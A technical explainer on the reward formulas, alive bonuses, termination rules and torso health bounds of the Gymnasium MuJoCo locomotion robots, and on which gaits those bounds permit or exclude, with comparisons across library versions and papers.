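# Health bounds in MuJoCo locomotion tasks and the gaits they exclude

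## How these simulated robots are rewarded and how an episode ends

Hopper, Walker2d, Ant, Humanoid, HalfCheetah and Swimmer are six simulated robots on which researchers test algorithms for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a sequence of decisions by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Each robot's task is to move forward. All except HalfCheetah and Swimmer also have *health bounds*, which are set ranges for state values such as the height or tilt of the torso. The run ends as soon as one of these values leaves its range.

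The physics comes from MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact), an engine that computes how jointed bodies move and what forces arise when they touch something. According to Google DeepMind's *Overview*, the company Roboti developed MuJoCo, and Google DeepMind later acquired it, made it free in October 2021 and released the source code in May 2022. The tasks come from Gym, a toolkit that *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) describes as a growing collection of test problems with a common interface. A few of the robot tasks are adapted from rllab, a slightly older collection introduced in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2016).

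The Farama Foundation maintains Gymnasium, the successor to Gym. The robot tasks have version numbers because scores from before and after a change to a task can't be compared. Version 5 arrived with Gymnasium 1.0 in October 2024, and the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* list no later version as of April 2026. The robot models are older than both libraries. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* dates them to about 2012 and describes them as unrealistic compared with actual robots, though hundreds of papers have used them.

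### The six bodies

Gymnasium's documentation describes each robot on its own page: see the Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, *Walker2D*, *Ant*, *Humanoid*, *Half Cheetah* and *Swimmer*.

Hopper is a single leg with a torso on top, and its task is to hop forward. It has four parts (torso, thigh, lower leg and foot) joined by three motorised hinges. It is planar, so it can move forward and back, rise and sink, and pitch over, but it cannot move or fall sideways. Walker2d adds a second leg, for a total of seven parts and six motorised hinges. It is also planar, and its task is to walk. Before version 5, its left foot had a friction of 1.9 and its right foot 0.9, so gaits from earlier versions come from a slightly asymmetric robot.

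HalfCheetah is a planar runner with a long torso, a front leg and a back leg. Six motors drive the thigh, shin and foot of each leg. Swimmer is a chain of three links with two motorised joints. It moves through a two-dimensional pool by bending against the drag of the fluid.

Ant and Humanoid move in three dimensions. Ant has a torso, four two-part legs and eight motors, and stands 75 centimetres tall. Humanoid has a torso, two legs, two arms and 17 motors. Its documentation gives the goal as walking forward as fast as possible "without falling over", and it is the only one of the six whose stated goal mentions falling.

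### Steps, returns and values

At each *step* of simulated time, the learning program receives an observation and outputs an action. For Hopper, the observation is eleven numbers (torso height and angle, joint angles, velocities) and the action is three numbers between −1 and 1, one for the torque at each hinge. A Hopper step lasts 0.008 seconds, which MuJoCo simulates in four increments of 0.002 seconds.

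A *policy* is the rule that turns what the program observes into an action, or into probabilities over actions. A Hopper policy might push hard with the foot whenever the torso begins to sink. An *episode* is one run from a starting position to a stop. A Hopper episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, or eight seconds. The *reward* is a single number the program receives after each step. Hopper gets a reward of about 3 for a step at a forward speed of two metres per second.

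The *return* is the sum of these rewards, usually with later ones counting for less. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

$$G = r_1 + \gamma\,r_2 + \gamma^2\,r_3 + \cdots$$

where $r_1$ is the reward for the coming step, $r_2$ the reward for the step after it, and so on, and $\gamma$, the *discount factor*, lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 1$ the return is a plain total, and a Hopper that merely stands for a full episode collects about 1,000. A common choice in training is 0.99. A reward that comes 100 steps later then counts for about 37% as much, and for Hopper 100 steps is less than a second. Researchers often train on the discounted return and then publish the undiscounted one, as Duan and colleagues did, so the number in a results table need not be the quantity that the algorithm maximised.

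The *value* of a state is the expected discounted return from that state onward under a given policy. If a Hopper could hop forever with a reward of 3 per step, the value with $\gamma = 0.99$ would be $3/(1-0.99) = 300$. If the Hopper is falling and can no longer recover, the value is at most a few points.

### The reward formula

All six robots use versions of one formula:

reward = alive bonus + forward reward − control cost − contact cost

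The *alive bonus* (`healthy_reward` in the code) is a fixed amount for every step on which the robot is within its health bounds. The *forward reward* is forward speed times a weight. The simulator takes the distance covered during the step and divides by the length of the step, measuring at the torso for Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, at the front tip for HalfCheetah and Swimmer, and at the centre of mass for Humanoid. The *control cost* discourages large torques: square each number in the action, add the squares, multiply by a weight. Only Ant and Humanoid have a *contact cost*, which works the same way on the external forces acting on the body. Version 5 has these defaults:

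| Robot | Motorised joints | Alive bonus | Forward weight | Control weight | Contact weight | Step (s) | 1,000 steps (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | none | 0.008 | 8 |
| Walker2d | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | none | 0.008 | 8 |
| Ant | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 50 |
| Humanoid | 17 | 5 | 1.25 | 0.1 | 0.0000005 | 0.015 | 15 |
| HalfCheetah | 6 | none | 1 | 0.1 | none | 0.05 | 50 |
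| Swimmer | 2 | none | 1 | 0.0001 | none | 0.04 | 40 |

The weights in each column look similar, but the balance between the reward terms differs a good deal from robot to robot. With every motor at full torque, the control cost is only 0.003 per step for Hopper and 0.006 for Walker2d. For Humanoid, whose actions are limited to ±0.4, it is at most 0.27, against an alive bonus of 5. For Ant, it can reach 4 per step, four times the alive bonus, so an Ant that thrashes its legs without getting anywhere has a clearly negative reward. Of the four robots with an alive bonus, only Ant can lose all of it to the control cost.

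Ant's contact cost is small, under about 0.04 per step, because the simulator clips each force to between −1 and 1 before squaring it. Humanoid's contact cost is capped at 10, twice the alive bonus, but the cost's weight is half a millionth, so only very large forces bring it near the cap. In version 4, a bug held Humanoid's contact cost at zero, and Ant's was off by default.

The alive bonus for a healthy step is also worth as much as moving at one metre per second in Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, and at four metres per second in Humanoid. A robot can therefore earn a fairly high reward by staying upright without moving forward. Pardo and colleagues trained agents with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard learning algorithm) at $\gamma = 1$ without including the remaining time in their observations, and the agents learned to stay in place and collect the bonus.

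These alive bonuses were mostly smaller in rllab. Hopper already had a bonus of 1, but Walker had none, Ant had 0.05 and the humanoids had 0.2. Tasks with the same names therefore have different incentives in rllab and Gym, and comparisons of how robots behave near a fall need to account for which of the two each paper used.

Gymnasium's own versions also differ, though by less. Before version 5, the simulator gave the alive bonus even on a step that left the robot unhealthy. Under the default settings, an episode ends at the first unhealthy step, so this added at most one bonus per episode. The Farama Foundation still reports faster learning after the fix.

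### Two ways for an episode to end

*Termination* ends an episode because of the robot's state, such as when Hopper's torso sinks to 0.7 metres. *Truncation* ends an episode at 1,000 steps for all six robots, regardless of their state. *Early termination* is termination before that limit, and in these tasks it always means that the robot has left its health bounds. This rule is on by default and can be turned off with the `terminate_when_unhealthy` setting. HalfCheetah and Swimmer never terminate, so all their episodes end by truncation.

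Termination and truncation may look the same to the robot, since in both cases the simulation stops and a new episode begins. They differ in how the learning program should estimate the rewards that would have followed. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes termination as entering an *absorbing state*, an imaginary state that the robot never leaves and in which every further reward is zero. Truncation involves no such state, because the robot could have gone on if the episode had not reached its time limit.

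Many learning algorithms need this distinction at every update. They keep an estimate $\hat{v}$ of the value of each state and correct it after each step toward a target $y$, which they compute from the reward $r$ just received and the estimated value of the next state $s'$. The rule that Pardo and colleagues give, for a task that has no natural time limit, is

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{after termination} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat{v}(s') & \text{otherwise, including after truncation} \end{cases}$$

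The Hopper in the earlier example earns 3 per step and has a value of 300. Halfway through an episode, its target is $3 + 0.99 \times 300 = 300$, so the estimate doesn't change. At step 1,000 the episode reaches its time limit while the Hopper is still hopping well. The target should still be 300, but a program that mistakes the time limit for a termination sets it to 3. Because Hopper's observation doesn't include the time, that program gets both targets for the same posture, and its estimate drifts to an average that is wrong for both. When the Hopper falls, the correct target is $r$ alone, because there are no later rewards. The fall sets the future value to zero, which is a loss only if the value it replaces was positive.

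The mistake was easy to make because, until version 0.26, Gym reported both endings through a single flag, `done`, and gave the reason separately, where many users overlooked it. In July 2022 the Farama Foundation checked Google's four top-ranked tutorials for DQN, a well-known algorithm of this kind, and found that only one handled the two cases properly (*Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*). Gym then split the flag into `terminated` and `truncated`. Older results on these robots may well contain the error. HalfCheetah and Swimmer are the most exposed, because a program that treats every `done` as a termination mishandles the end of every episode they finish.

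Leaving the health bounds counts as termination. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* lists a robot falling down under termination and a robot "going out of bounds" under truncation, but "bounds" there means the edges of the area in which the robot may move.

Hopper moves differently when training handles the time limit correctly. Pardo and colleagues trained it on episodes of only 200 steps, or 1.6 seconds, and kept the next state's value in the target at the time limit. The resulting policy hopped for at least a million steps, more than two hours of simulated time. They also made the time limit a real part of the task, and the program received the remaining time as an input. Hopper then learned to hop efficiently and throw itself forward at the very end, in what they call a "photo finish". The robot would have fallen and terminated the episode if the time limit had not ended it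 first.

That last leap suggests how loosely the reward constrains movement. The documentation describes hopping, walking and running, but Duan and colleagues state the goal for all their locomotion tasks as moving forward as quickly as possible, and the forward reward measures forward speed. Added up over an episode without discounting, it equals the distance covered divided by the duration of a time step. Hopper therefore earns 125 points per metre, whether it hops or drags itself along the floor. The forward reward alone does not stop a robot from crawling, rolling or falling forward.

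## The height, angle and state bounds of Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid

Four of the six robots have health bounds that rule out some of these movements. All four have a range for torso height. Hopper and Walker2d also have a range for torso angle, and Hopper and Ant have a test on their other state values. The table lists the version 5 defaults from the Farama Foundation's documentation, alongside each robot's starting height.

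| Robot | Starting height (m) | Healthy height (m) | Healthy torso angle | Other state values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1.25 | above 0.7 | within 0.2 rad (11.5°) of upright | each between −100 and 100 |
| Walker2d | 1.25 | 0.8 to 2.0 | within 1 rad (57.3°) of upright | no test |
| Ant | 0.75 | 0.2 to 1.0 | no test | all finite |
| Humanoid | 1.4 | 1.0 to 2.0 | no test | no test |

Height here means the height of the torso's centre. Hopper's model file, which the blog post *Mujoco* (2020) reprints, defines the torso as an upright rod about half a metre long, centred 1.25 metres above the floor. When the centre sinks to 0.7 metres, the bottom of an upright torso is about 45 centimetres above the floor, and the leg below it must bend sharply.

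The robots start in slightly random positions, but always well inside the bounds. The starting height varies by at most 5 millimetres either way for Hopper and Walker2d, one centimetre for Humanoid and ten centimetres for Ant, which starts between 0.65 and 0.85 metres. From the standard starting height, Humanoid's torso can sink by 29% before the episode ends, Walker2d's by 36%, Hopper's by 44% and Ant's by 73%.

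A height exactly on a limit counts as unhealthy for Hopper and Walker2d but healthy for Ant and Humanoid. This hardly matters, because a simulated height almost never equals a limit exactly.

### What each test is for

The lower height limit detects falls. For Hopper, the Farama Foundation describes a height below 0.7 metres as "usually meaning that it has fallen". A very deep crouch also fails the test.

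The angle test can detect a fall sooner. Suppose that a robot topples like a stiff pole pivoting at its foot. Its torso height is then

$$h = h_0 \cos\theta$$

where $h_0$ is the starting height and $\theta$ the lean from vertical. Hopper reaches its angle limit of 11.5° while its torso is still about 1.2 metres up. The height test alone would let it lean to 56°. For Walker2d the order is reversed: the torso is already down to 0.8 metres at 50°, before it reaches the angle limit of 57.3°. Walker2d's angle limit therefore matters mainly when the torso pitches over while the legs still hold it up. If a Hopper's leg folds under an upright torso, on the other hand, only the height test catches it.

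Ant and Humanoid have no orientation test. A Humanoid that topples stiffly reaches its minimum healthy height at a tilt of about 44°, so this bound works as a crude tilt test as long as the legs stay straight. Ant's height range is much wider for its size, and an Ant on its back counts as healthy if its torso is between 0.2 and 1.0 metres above the ground.

The simulator does have the information for such a test. Hopper and Walker2d are planar, so a single number, the pitch, describes their tilt. For robots that move in three dimensions, MuJoCo stores the torso's orientation as a *quaternion*, a set of four numbers $(w, x, y, z)$ that together describe a rotation. The tilt $\varphi$ away from upright follows from two of them:

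$$\cos\varphi = 1 - 2(x^2 + y^2)$$

This value is 1 for an upright torso, 0 for one lying on its side and −1 for one upside down. Ant and Humanoid policies receive all four numbers in their observations, but the health test doesn't use them to work out the tilt.

Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid also have an upper height limit, for which the documentation gives no reason. Walker2d starts with straight legs, so its torso can reach the two-metre limit only if its feet are about 75 centimetres off the ground. That limit would catch an extreme jump or a simulation fault that threw the robot into the air.

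Hopper's limit of 100 and Ant's finiteness test are meant to catch numerical faults in the simulation, not falls. A physics engine advances in small, fixed time steps. When forces or speeds become very large, the error from one step can make the next one worse, until the values become enormous and the simulation is said to have "blown up". State values may then become infinite or undefined (NaN, "not a number"), and Ant's test ends the episode as soon as any of them does.

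Hopper's test can end an episode earlier, because it fails when any value reaches 100. It covers ten values: the torso angle, the three joint angles and six velocities. The angles can't realistically reach 100 radians, because the torso angle would fail its own test first and the joints have stops at 150 degrees (about 2.6 radians) or less. To fail on a velocity, Hopper would have to travel at 100 metres per second or turn a joint at about 16 revolutions per second.

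The simulator clips the velocities in Hopper's observations to between −10 and 10, so the policy never receives a value near 100. The health test uses the unclipped velocities. If it used the clipped ones, no velocity could make it fail.

Walker2d and Humanoid have no separate test for numerical blow-ups, but their height test catches some of them. An infinite or undefined height fails this test and ends the episode. If a joint's velocity becomes extremely large, the episode continues until the fault also moves the torso out of bounds.

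Some newer software uses a separate test for each of these purposes. The robot-learning library mjlab, from mujocolab, has one test for a body that is too low, another for the angle between the robot's up axis and the vertical, and a third for infinite or undefined values. The documentation calls the third a "safety net" for simulations that have diverged.

### One step in code

In outline, a single step of Hopper in version 5 runs as follows, with the default settings written in:

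```
x_before = torso's forward position
simulate 4 increments of 0.002 s with the chosen action
x_velocity = (torso's forward position - x_before) / 0.008

healthy = (height > 0.7)
          and (-0.2 < angle < 0.2)
          and (all ten state values are between -100 and 100)

reward = x_velocity + (1 if healthy else 0) - 0.001 * sum(action ** 2)
terminated = terminate_when_unhealthy and (not healthy)
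```

*Mujoco* includes the printed result of one real step, from version 3 of the task. Hopper has just started and is standing almost still. The action is full torque at the foot and none at the other two joints. After the step, the torso is at 1.249 metres with an angle of −0.004 radians, and the largest of the other values is the foot's angular velocity, at −1.4 radians per second. Hopper is therefore healthy. The torso has drifted backwards at just under 0.01 metres per second, so the reward is

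$$1 - 0.0099 - 0.001 = 0.989$$

and the episode continues.

The health test uses only the state at the end of each step. If Hopper's torso dips below 0.7 metres and comes back up within the same 0.008-second step, the episode continues. Ant's steps last 0.05 seconds, so its torso has more time to leave the bounds and return.

The robot is still rewarded for the step that takes it out of bounds. A Hopper that throws itself forward and lands outside its bounds collects the forward reward for that step, and so does one whose simulation blows up. If a fault moves the torso forward by a metre in one step, the simulator computes a speed of 125 metres per second and adds 125 to the reward, about as much as Hopper earns in 40 steps of good hopping. The test for blow-ups doesn't cancel this reward, but it prevents any more like it.

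### Turning termination off

With `terminate_when_unhealthy=False`, the last line of the code always returns false, and every episode lasts the full 1,000 steps. The simulator still tests the robot's health, but only the alive bonus depends on the result. A fallen Hopper doesn't receive the bonus of 1 point per step, but it can still earn forward reward from the floor, and it gets the bonus again if it stands up.

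The health bounds then penalize certain postures, because an unhealthy robot loses the alive bonus and has to move faster to make up for it.

A researcher can also keep termination on and make the height and angle ranges infinite. Every posture then counts as healthy, so the robot collects the alive bonus even while lying on its back. Both settings let an episode continue after the robot falls, but they reward the fallen robot differently, so researchers who run an experiment "without health bounds" need to specify which one they used. If the simulation blows up, Hopper's limit of 100 and Ant's finiteness test can still end the episode when the height and angle ranges are infinite, but not when termination is off.

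### The alive bonus on the final step

The code above withholds the alive bonus on an unhealthy step, which is the version 5 rule. The Farama Foundation's changelog describes the earlier behaviour as a bug that gave the bonus on every step, even to an unhealthy robot. The older code shows that the bug was narrower than this suggests. In the version 3 code that *Mujoco* reprints, the rule for the bonus amounts to

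```
bonus = healthy_reward * (healthy or terminate_when_unhealthy)
```

The changelog lists no change to this rule in version 4. MushroomRL, a separate library, still uses the same line (*Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.mujoco_envs.hopper*).

With termination on, the expression in brackets is always true, so the robot received one undue bonus on the step that ended the episode. With termination off, the expression reduces to `healthy`, so the older code gave a fallen robot no bonus while it stayed down. Experiments that turned termination off in version 3 or 4 therefore used the same bonus rule as version 5. Version 2 had no setting for turning termination off. Its Walker2d code added a fixed bonus of 1 to every step, including the last, and always ended the episode when the robot left the bounds.

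The old rule gave robots the alive bonus even on the step when they fell. The fix removes that bonus, which is 1 point for Hopper, Walker2d and Ant and 5 points for Humanoid. A Humanoid that falls on its twentieth step used to collect 100 points in alive bonuses and now collects 95. The change matters more early in training, when robots fall quickly, and makes no difference to a policy that keeps its robot healthy for all 1,000 steps. The Farama Foundation saw faster learning after the change, possibly because the fatal step no longer earns the same bonus as a safe one, but its announcement gives no figure for the improvement.

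Gym's Hopper code leaves the robot's forward position out of the ±100 test, but MushroomRL's includes it, so a MushroomRL Hopper becomes unhealthy once it is 100 metres from the start. This never happens in an ordinary eight-second episode, because the robot would have to average 12.5 metres per second, and Gymnasium's reward threshold for Hopper, 3,800 points, corresponds to about 2.8. In a much longer run, such as the million steps of hopping that Pardo and colleagues obtained, the test would end the episode while the robot was still hopping well.

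### Where the numbers come from

Gym's height and angle limits were already in rllab, except for Humanoid's height range. The supplement to the paper by Duan and colleagues lists 0.7 metres and 0.2 radians for Hopper, 0.8 to 2.0 metres and 1 radian for Walker, and 0.2 to 1.0 metres for Ant. Rllab's two humanoids, one with 10 motorised joints and one with 28, both had a range of 0.8 to 2.0 metres. Gym's Humanoid has 17 motorised joints and a minimum torso height of 1.0 metre, 20 centimetres higher than in rllab.

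The supplement lists these numbers without explaining how Duan and colleagues chose them. Hopper's limit of 0.2 radians on torso lean also appears in the supplement's simpler cart-pole task, where a cart moves back and forth to keep a hinged pole upright and the episode ends if the pole leans further than that. Hopper therefore has to keep its torso as close to vertical as the pole while hopping forward. The supplement includes neither the limit of 100 nor a finiteness test for any of the locomotion tasks, but both appear in early Gym documentation for Hopper.

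Some of the inequalities in the Hopper bounds are reversed in these older documents. According to the rllab supplement, a Hopper episode ends when $|\theta_y| < 0.2$, where $\theta_y$ is the torso's forward pitch. Hopper starts upright, with a pitch close to zero, so this rule would end every episode on its first step. The sign should be $>$, as it is in the supplement's entries for Walker and cart-pole balancing.

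The early Gym documentation, which the Farama Foundation's current pages have replaced, contains the same mistake and adds a second one. According to it, an episode ends when Hopper's height "becomes greater than 0.7 metres (hopper has hopped too high)". Both the inequality and the explanation are wrong, because Hopper starts at 1.25 metres and has no upper height limit.

The form of the old code probably caused these errors. The old Walker2d code that *Mujoco* reprints, for example, sets the end-of-episode flag by putting a single `not` in front of the height and angle conditions for staying healthy. A writer who copies those conditions into a list of reasons for termination but overlooks the `not` reverses their meaning. The version 5 documentation gives the correct inequalities for Hopper.

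### Bounds for other bodies

Height limits are specific to a robot's body. Version 5 lets users load other robot models into these tasks, and the Farama Foundation advises them to set the height range based on the robot's height, with three examples in its announcement.

| Robot | Type | Task it is loaded into | Healthy height (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANYmal | four-legged | Ant | 0.48 to 0.68 |
| Go1 | four-legged, smaller | Ant | 0.195 to 0.75 |
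| OP3 | small humanoid | Humanoid | 0.275 to 0.5 |

OP3 needs its own height range. The top of that range is half of Humanoid's default minimum height of 1.0 metre, so every episode would end after one step with the default bounds. ANYmal would run with Ant's default range, but it could sink to less than half of its recommended minimum height and still count as healthy. ANYmal's recommended range is only 20 centimetres wide, a quarter as wide as Ant's. Go1's range is almost three times as wide as ANYmal's, even though Go1 is the smaller robot, so the two ranges differ in strictness as well as scale.

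The Farama Foundation recommends Ant as the starting point for four-legged robots and Humanoid for two-legged ones. Neither task has an orientation test, so a robot loaded into either has none unless the user adds one.

Researchers also choose different bounds for the four standard bodies. In *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient*, You, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Hopper, Walker, Ant and Humanoid in a different simulator, Genesis, with policies that received only camera images. The next table compares their healthy ranges with the older ones.

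| Robot | Duan and colleagues | Gymnasium version 5 | You and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | above 0.7 m; 0.2 rad | above 0.7 m; 0.2 rad; values within 100 | −0.45 to 15 m (relative); joint speeds up to 100 |
| Walker | 0.8 to 2.0 m; 1 rad | 0.8 to 2.0 m; 1 rad | −0.5 to 0.7 m (relative); 1 rad |
| Ant | 0.2 to 1.0 m | 0.2 to 1.0 m; finite values | 0.27 to 1.3 m |
| Humanoid | 0.8 to 2.0 m | 1.0 to 2.0 m | 0.74 to 2.0 m |

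Some heights in the last column are negative because You and colleagues measure the position of the joint that lets the torso move up and down for the two planar robots, not the torso's height above the floor. If zero on that scale is the usual starting height of 1.25 metres, Hopper's minimum height is 0.8 metres and Walker's range is 0.75 to 1.95 metres, all within 10 centimetres of the Gymnasium limits.

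Hopper's angle limit, however, is gone. You and colleagues include the torso's pitch $\theta$ in the reward instead, through the term

$$1 - (\theta/\theta_{\max})^2$$

which is 1 for an upright torso and falls below zero once the pitch exceeds $\theta_{\max}$. Hopper can therefore lean well past 11.5 degrees, lose some reward for it and recover, where in Gymnasium the episode would already be over. Ant and Humanoid likewise get a small reward for keeping the torso upright, and no angle ends their episodes.

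You and colleagues also explain that their conditions are meant to end an episode when the robot has clearly fallen, when it has left the camera's view or when the simulation has become non-physical. The camera's view matters because a policy that receives only images can't control a robot outside the frame. Hopper's joint-speed limit of 100 has the same value as Gymnasium's velocity limit, and Hopper's height limit of 15 metres is far above any real hop.

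## Which movements the bounds rule out and which they let through

Apart from the tests for numerical faults, the health bounds apply only to the torso. The feet, knees and arms can move in any way as long as the torso stays within its height range and, for Hopper and Walker2d, its tilt range. The table shows whether the default settings allow some example movements. Its entries follow from the bounds and the robots' dimensions, not from experiments.

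| Movement | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawling or sliding on the torso | ends the episode | ends the episode | allowed | ends the episode |
| Lying upside down | ends the episode | ends the episode | allowed | ends the episode |
| Tilting the torso by 45° | ends the episode | allowed | allowed | allowed if the torso stays above 1 m |
| Somersault | ends the episode | ends the episode | allowed if the torso stays below 1 m | allowed if the torso stays above 1 m |
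| Facing sideways or backwards while moving forward | impossible | impossible | allowed | allowed |

### Hopper and Walker2d

Hopper has the least freedom of the four. To crawl, it would have to lower its torso almost to the floor and tilt it towards the horizontal, but it would fail the angle test long before reaching that position.

Kneeling is a closer case. In the model file that *Mujoco* reprints, the thigh is 45 centimetres long from hip to knee and has a radius of 5 centimetres. The torso's centre is 20 centimetres above the hip. If Hopper kneels on the floor with its thigh and torso upright, the height of the torso's centre is

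$$0.05 + 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.70 \text{ m}$$

When Hopper kneels with its thigh vertical, its torso is exactly at the minimum height, and a height at the limit counts as unhealthy. If the thigh leans at all, the torso is lower still. The match may be a coincidence, but it means that Hopper can't shuffle along on its knee.

The health bounds require Hopper to move on its foot, which is about half a metre long, a third of the robot's height. They allow it to stand still, rock on the foot, hop in either direction or leap with no limit on height. *Diversity Is All You Need* (2018) describes a method for training a program to find many distinguishable skills without a task reward. On Hopper, the method found balancing, hopping forward, hopping backward and diving, in which the robot lunges forward and falls.

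Neither Hopper nor Walker2d can somersault. A somersault turns the torso through 360°, and Hopper reaches its angle limit after 3% of that turn and Walker2d after 16%. Walker2d can still run bent far forward. If its torso is centred 20 centimetres above the hips, as Hopper's is, tilting to the 57° limit lowers the centre by only about 9 centimetres, so Walker2d can pass the height test with its legs nearly straight.

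The bounds also don't require Walker2d to walk. It may hop on one leg and drag the other, or jump with both feet together. Kneeling should put its torso further below the minimum height than it does for Hopper, because both torsos start at the same height and Walker2d's minimum is 10 centimetres higher.

### Hopper's backflips

Hopper's body can do a backflip, but the angle bound rules it out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes training Hopper to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, without a hand-written reward formula. A person watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better clip in each pair. A neural network learned to predict a reward that would explain these choices, and a standard algorithm trained the policy on the predicted reward. The researchers made the 900 comparisons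 themselves in less than an hour.

Under Gym's default rule, every backflip attempt would have ended before the torso had turned 12°. Christiano and colleagues had removed termination from all their robot tasks because they wanted to know whether a program could learn a task from human choices alone, without access to the real reward. An episode that stops when the robot falls reveals something about the task, so the program could have learned to stay upright partly from the episode endings, and the researchers might have credited the human feedback.

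"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" replaced termination with a penalty that encourages the robot to keep its state values within the same ranges. The program had to learn this penalty, and every episode had the same length. The penalty is part of the reward, so a person who wants a different movement can train the robot on a different reward, whereas termination applies whatever movement the person wants.

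*Preference Transformer* (2023) produced double and triple backflips. Hopper learned the double backflip from 300 comparisons when the predicted reward took the preceding movement into account, but failed to learn it when the predicted reward depended only on the current moment.

Even with termination turned off, the standard reward would be unsuitable for backflips. MuJoCo doesn't reset a hinge's angle after a full turn, so one backflip changes Hopper's torso angle by about 6.28 radians. The robot is upright again, but the health test requires an angle within 0.2 radians of zero, so Hopper would get no alive bonus for the rest of the episode unless it flipped back the other way.

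### Humanoid

Humanoid only requires the torso to stay between 1.0 and 2.0 metres high. This rules out crawling and rolling along the floor, which both put the torso well below a metre. A somersault in the air is allowed if the torso stays at least a metre up throughout, but the torso starts at only 1.4 metres.

Within the health bounds, the reward hardly distinguishes one gait from another. The forward reward in the Farama Foundation's documentation has no term for posture or the direction the robot faces, so Humanoid may run sideways or backwards as long as it moves in the rewarded direction.

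It may also flail its arms. Six of its 17 motors are in the arms, and running all six at full torque costs

$$0.1 \times 6 \times 0.4^2 = 0.096$$

points per step, compared with an alive bonus of 5. An extra 8 centimetres per second of forward speed is enough to pay for it. If flailing helps the robot even slightly with speed or balance, the reward favours it.

A different termination rule doesn't necessarily produce a more natural gait. In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, Heess, TB and colleagues (2017) trained a humanoid with 21 motorised joints to cross terrain with gaps, hurdles and walls. Of the two rules they tried, one ended the episode when the distance between head and feet fell below 0.9 metres, and the other when the head came within 1.1 metres of the ground.

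These rules exclude different postures. If the head-to-feet rule uses straight-line distance, it would miss a humanoid that topples over stiffly, because the head stays far from the feet. The rule would catch a humanoid that folds up. The head-to-ground rule catches both, but allows a crouch or a twisted posture as long as the head stays high enough.

With these rules, the humanoid still learned gaits that Heess and colleagues call "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory". They attribute this to its many joints, which give it many ways to exploit gaps in the task's specification or get stuck in a mediocre solution. Training runs that differed only in their random starting conditions produced quite different gaits. Some of the odd gaits were slower to learn or received less reward, but others did about as well as the natural-looking ones, so more training alone would probably not have removed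 them.

The results also depended on the termination rule, the algorithm, the reward and several other choices. Heess and colleagues don't report the two rules separately, so their experiment doesn't show which produced better gaits. They did get several good-looking runs on every type of terrain.

Another option is to test for contact with the ground. *DeepMimic* (2018), which trained simulated characters to imitate recorded human movements, ended an episode when certain body parts, such as the torso or head, touched the ground, which it describes as a way to discourage unwanted behaviour. A contact rule excludes different movements from Gym's bounds. Under such a rule, a Hopper could do a backflip if it landed on its foot, and a Humanoid could crouch to any depth, but an Ant could no longer slide on its belly.

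### Ant

Ant's minimum height of 0.2 metres looks as if it should prevent belly-sliding too. Whether it does depends on the size of the torso, which is a sphere. In blueprints' *Tutorial*, a guide to a modelling library that rebuilds the Gym Ant "fairly accurately", the sphere has a radius of 0.25 metres. The robot's documented weight provides a check on this figure. The tutorial sets the density to 5 kilograms per cubic metre, so the torso should weigh

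$$5 \times \tfrac{4}{3}\pi \times 0.25^3 = 0.32725 \text{ kg}$$

The Farama Foundation gives the torso's weight as 327.25 grams, which matches to the last digit.

When the Ant's torso rests on the floor, its centre is 25 centimetres up, 5 centimetres above the lower health limit. The Ant would have to sink 5 centimetres into the floor to become unhealthy, which an ordinary fall shouldn't cause, so the limit rules out almost no movements on flat ground. The Ant can slide on its belly or lie on its back and still collect the alive bonus. If it lies still on its back for a whole episode, it earns 1,000 points in bonuses and loses at most about 40 to the contact cost.

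The Ant documentation does not include an angle range among the task's health tests. *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (2023) lists one, as if Ant's tests were the same as Walker2d's.

The upper limit of one metre has more effect. Ant starts with its torso at about 0.75 metres, so a leap from that height can raise it by at most about 25 centimetres. Under normal gravity, such a leap lasts about 0.45 seconds, or nine environment steps. Higher leaps count as unhealthy and end the episode, as does a cartwheel that lifts the torso over an outstretched leg and above one metre. An Ant lying on its back still counts as healthy.

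Several groups have added their own test for inverted Ants. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) trained Ants to navigate mazes and treated an Ant as dead if its torso sank below 0.2 metres or turned upside down. Given the torso's radius, the orientation test must account for nearly all of these deaths. The library layeredrl includes an add-on for Ant that ends the episode once the torso tilts past 90°. *Continual Learning of Control Primitives* (2020) subtracted 300 points if its Ant, whose motors were a quarter as strong as usual, flipped over.

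Papers disagree on how serious a flip is. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* states that a flipped Ant can't recover, which makes the rest of the episode useless. *Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning* (2023) ended the episode only after the Ant had been upside down for a full second, with the stated aim of letting it recover from falls. It counted the Ant as upside down when it tilted more than 2.7 radians (155°), so lying on its side didn't end the episode. The standard rule already allows recovery on flat ground, so the new rule was stricter about lying upside down and more lenient about jumping.

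These changes suggest that Ants end up on their backs often enough to be a nuisance, but they don't show that an inverted Ant can outrun an upright one. The evidence that unusual gaits can be fast is better. In *A Unified Algorithm Framework for Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* (2022), an Ant trained without task reward learned to roll to the right by running on one leg and then another. The paper describes this as a faster way to move and contrasts it with a second Ant that walked by alternating its front and back legs.

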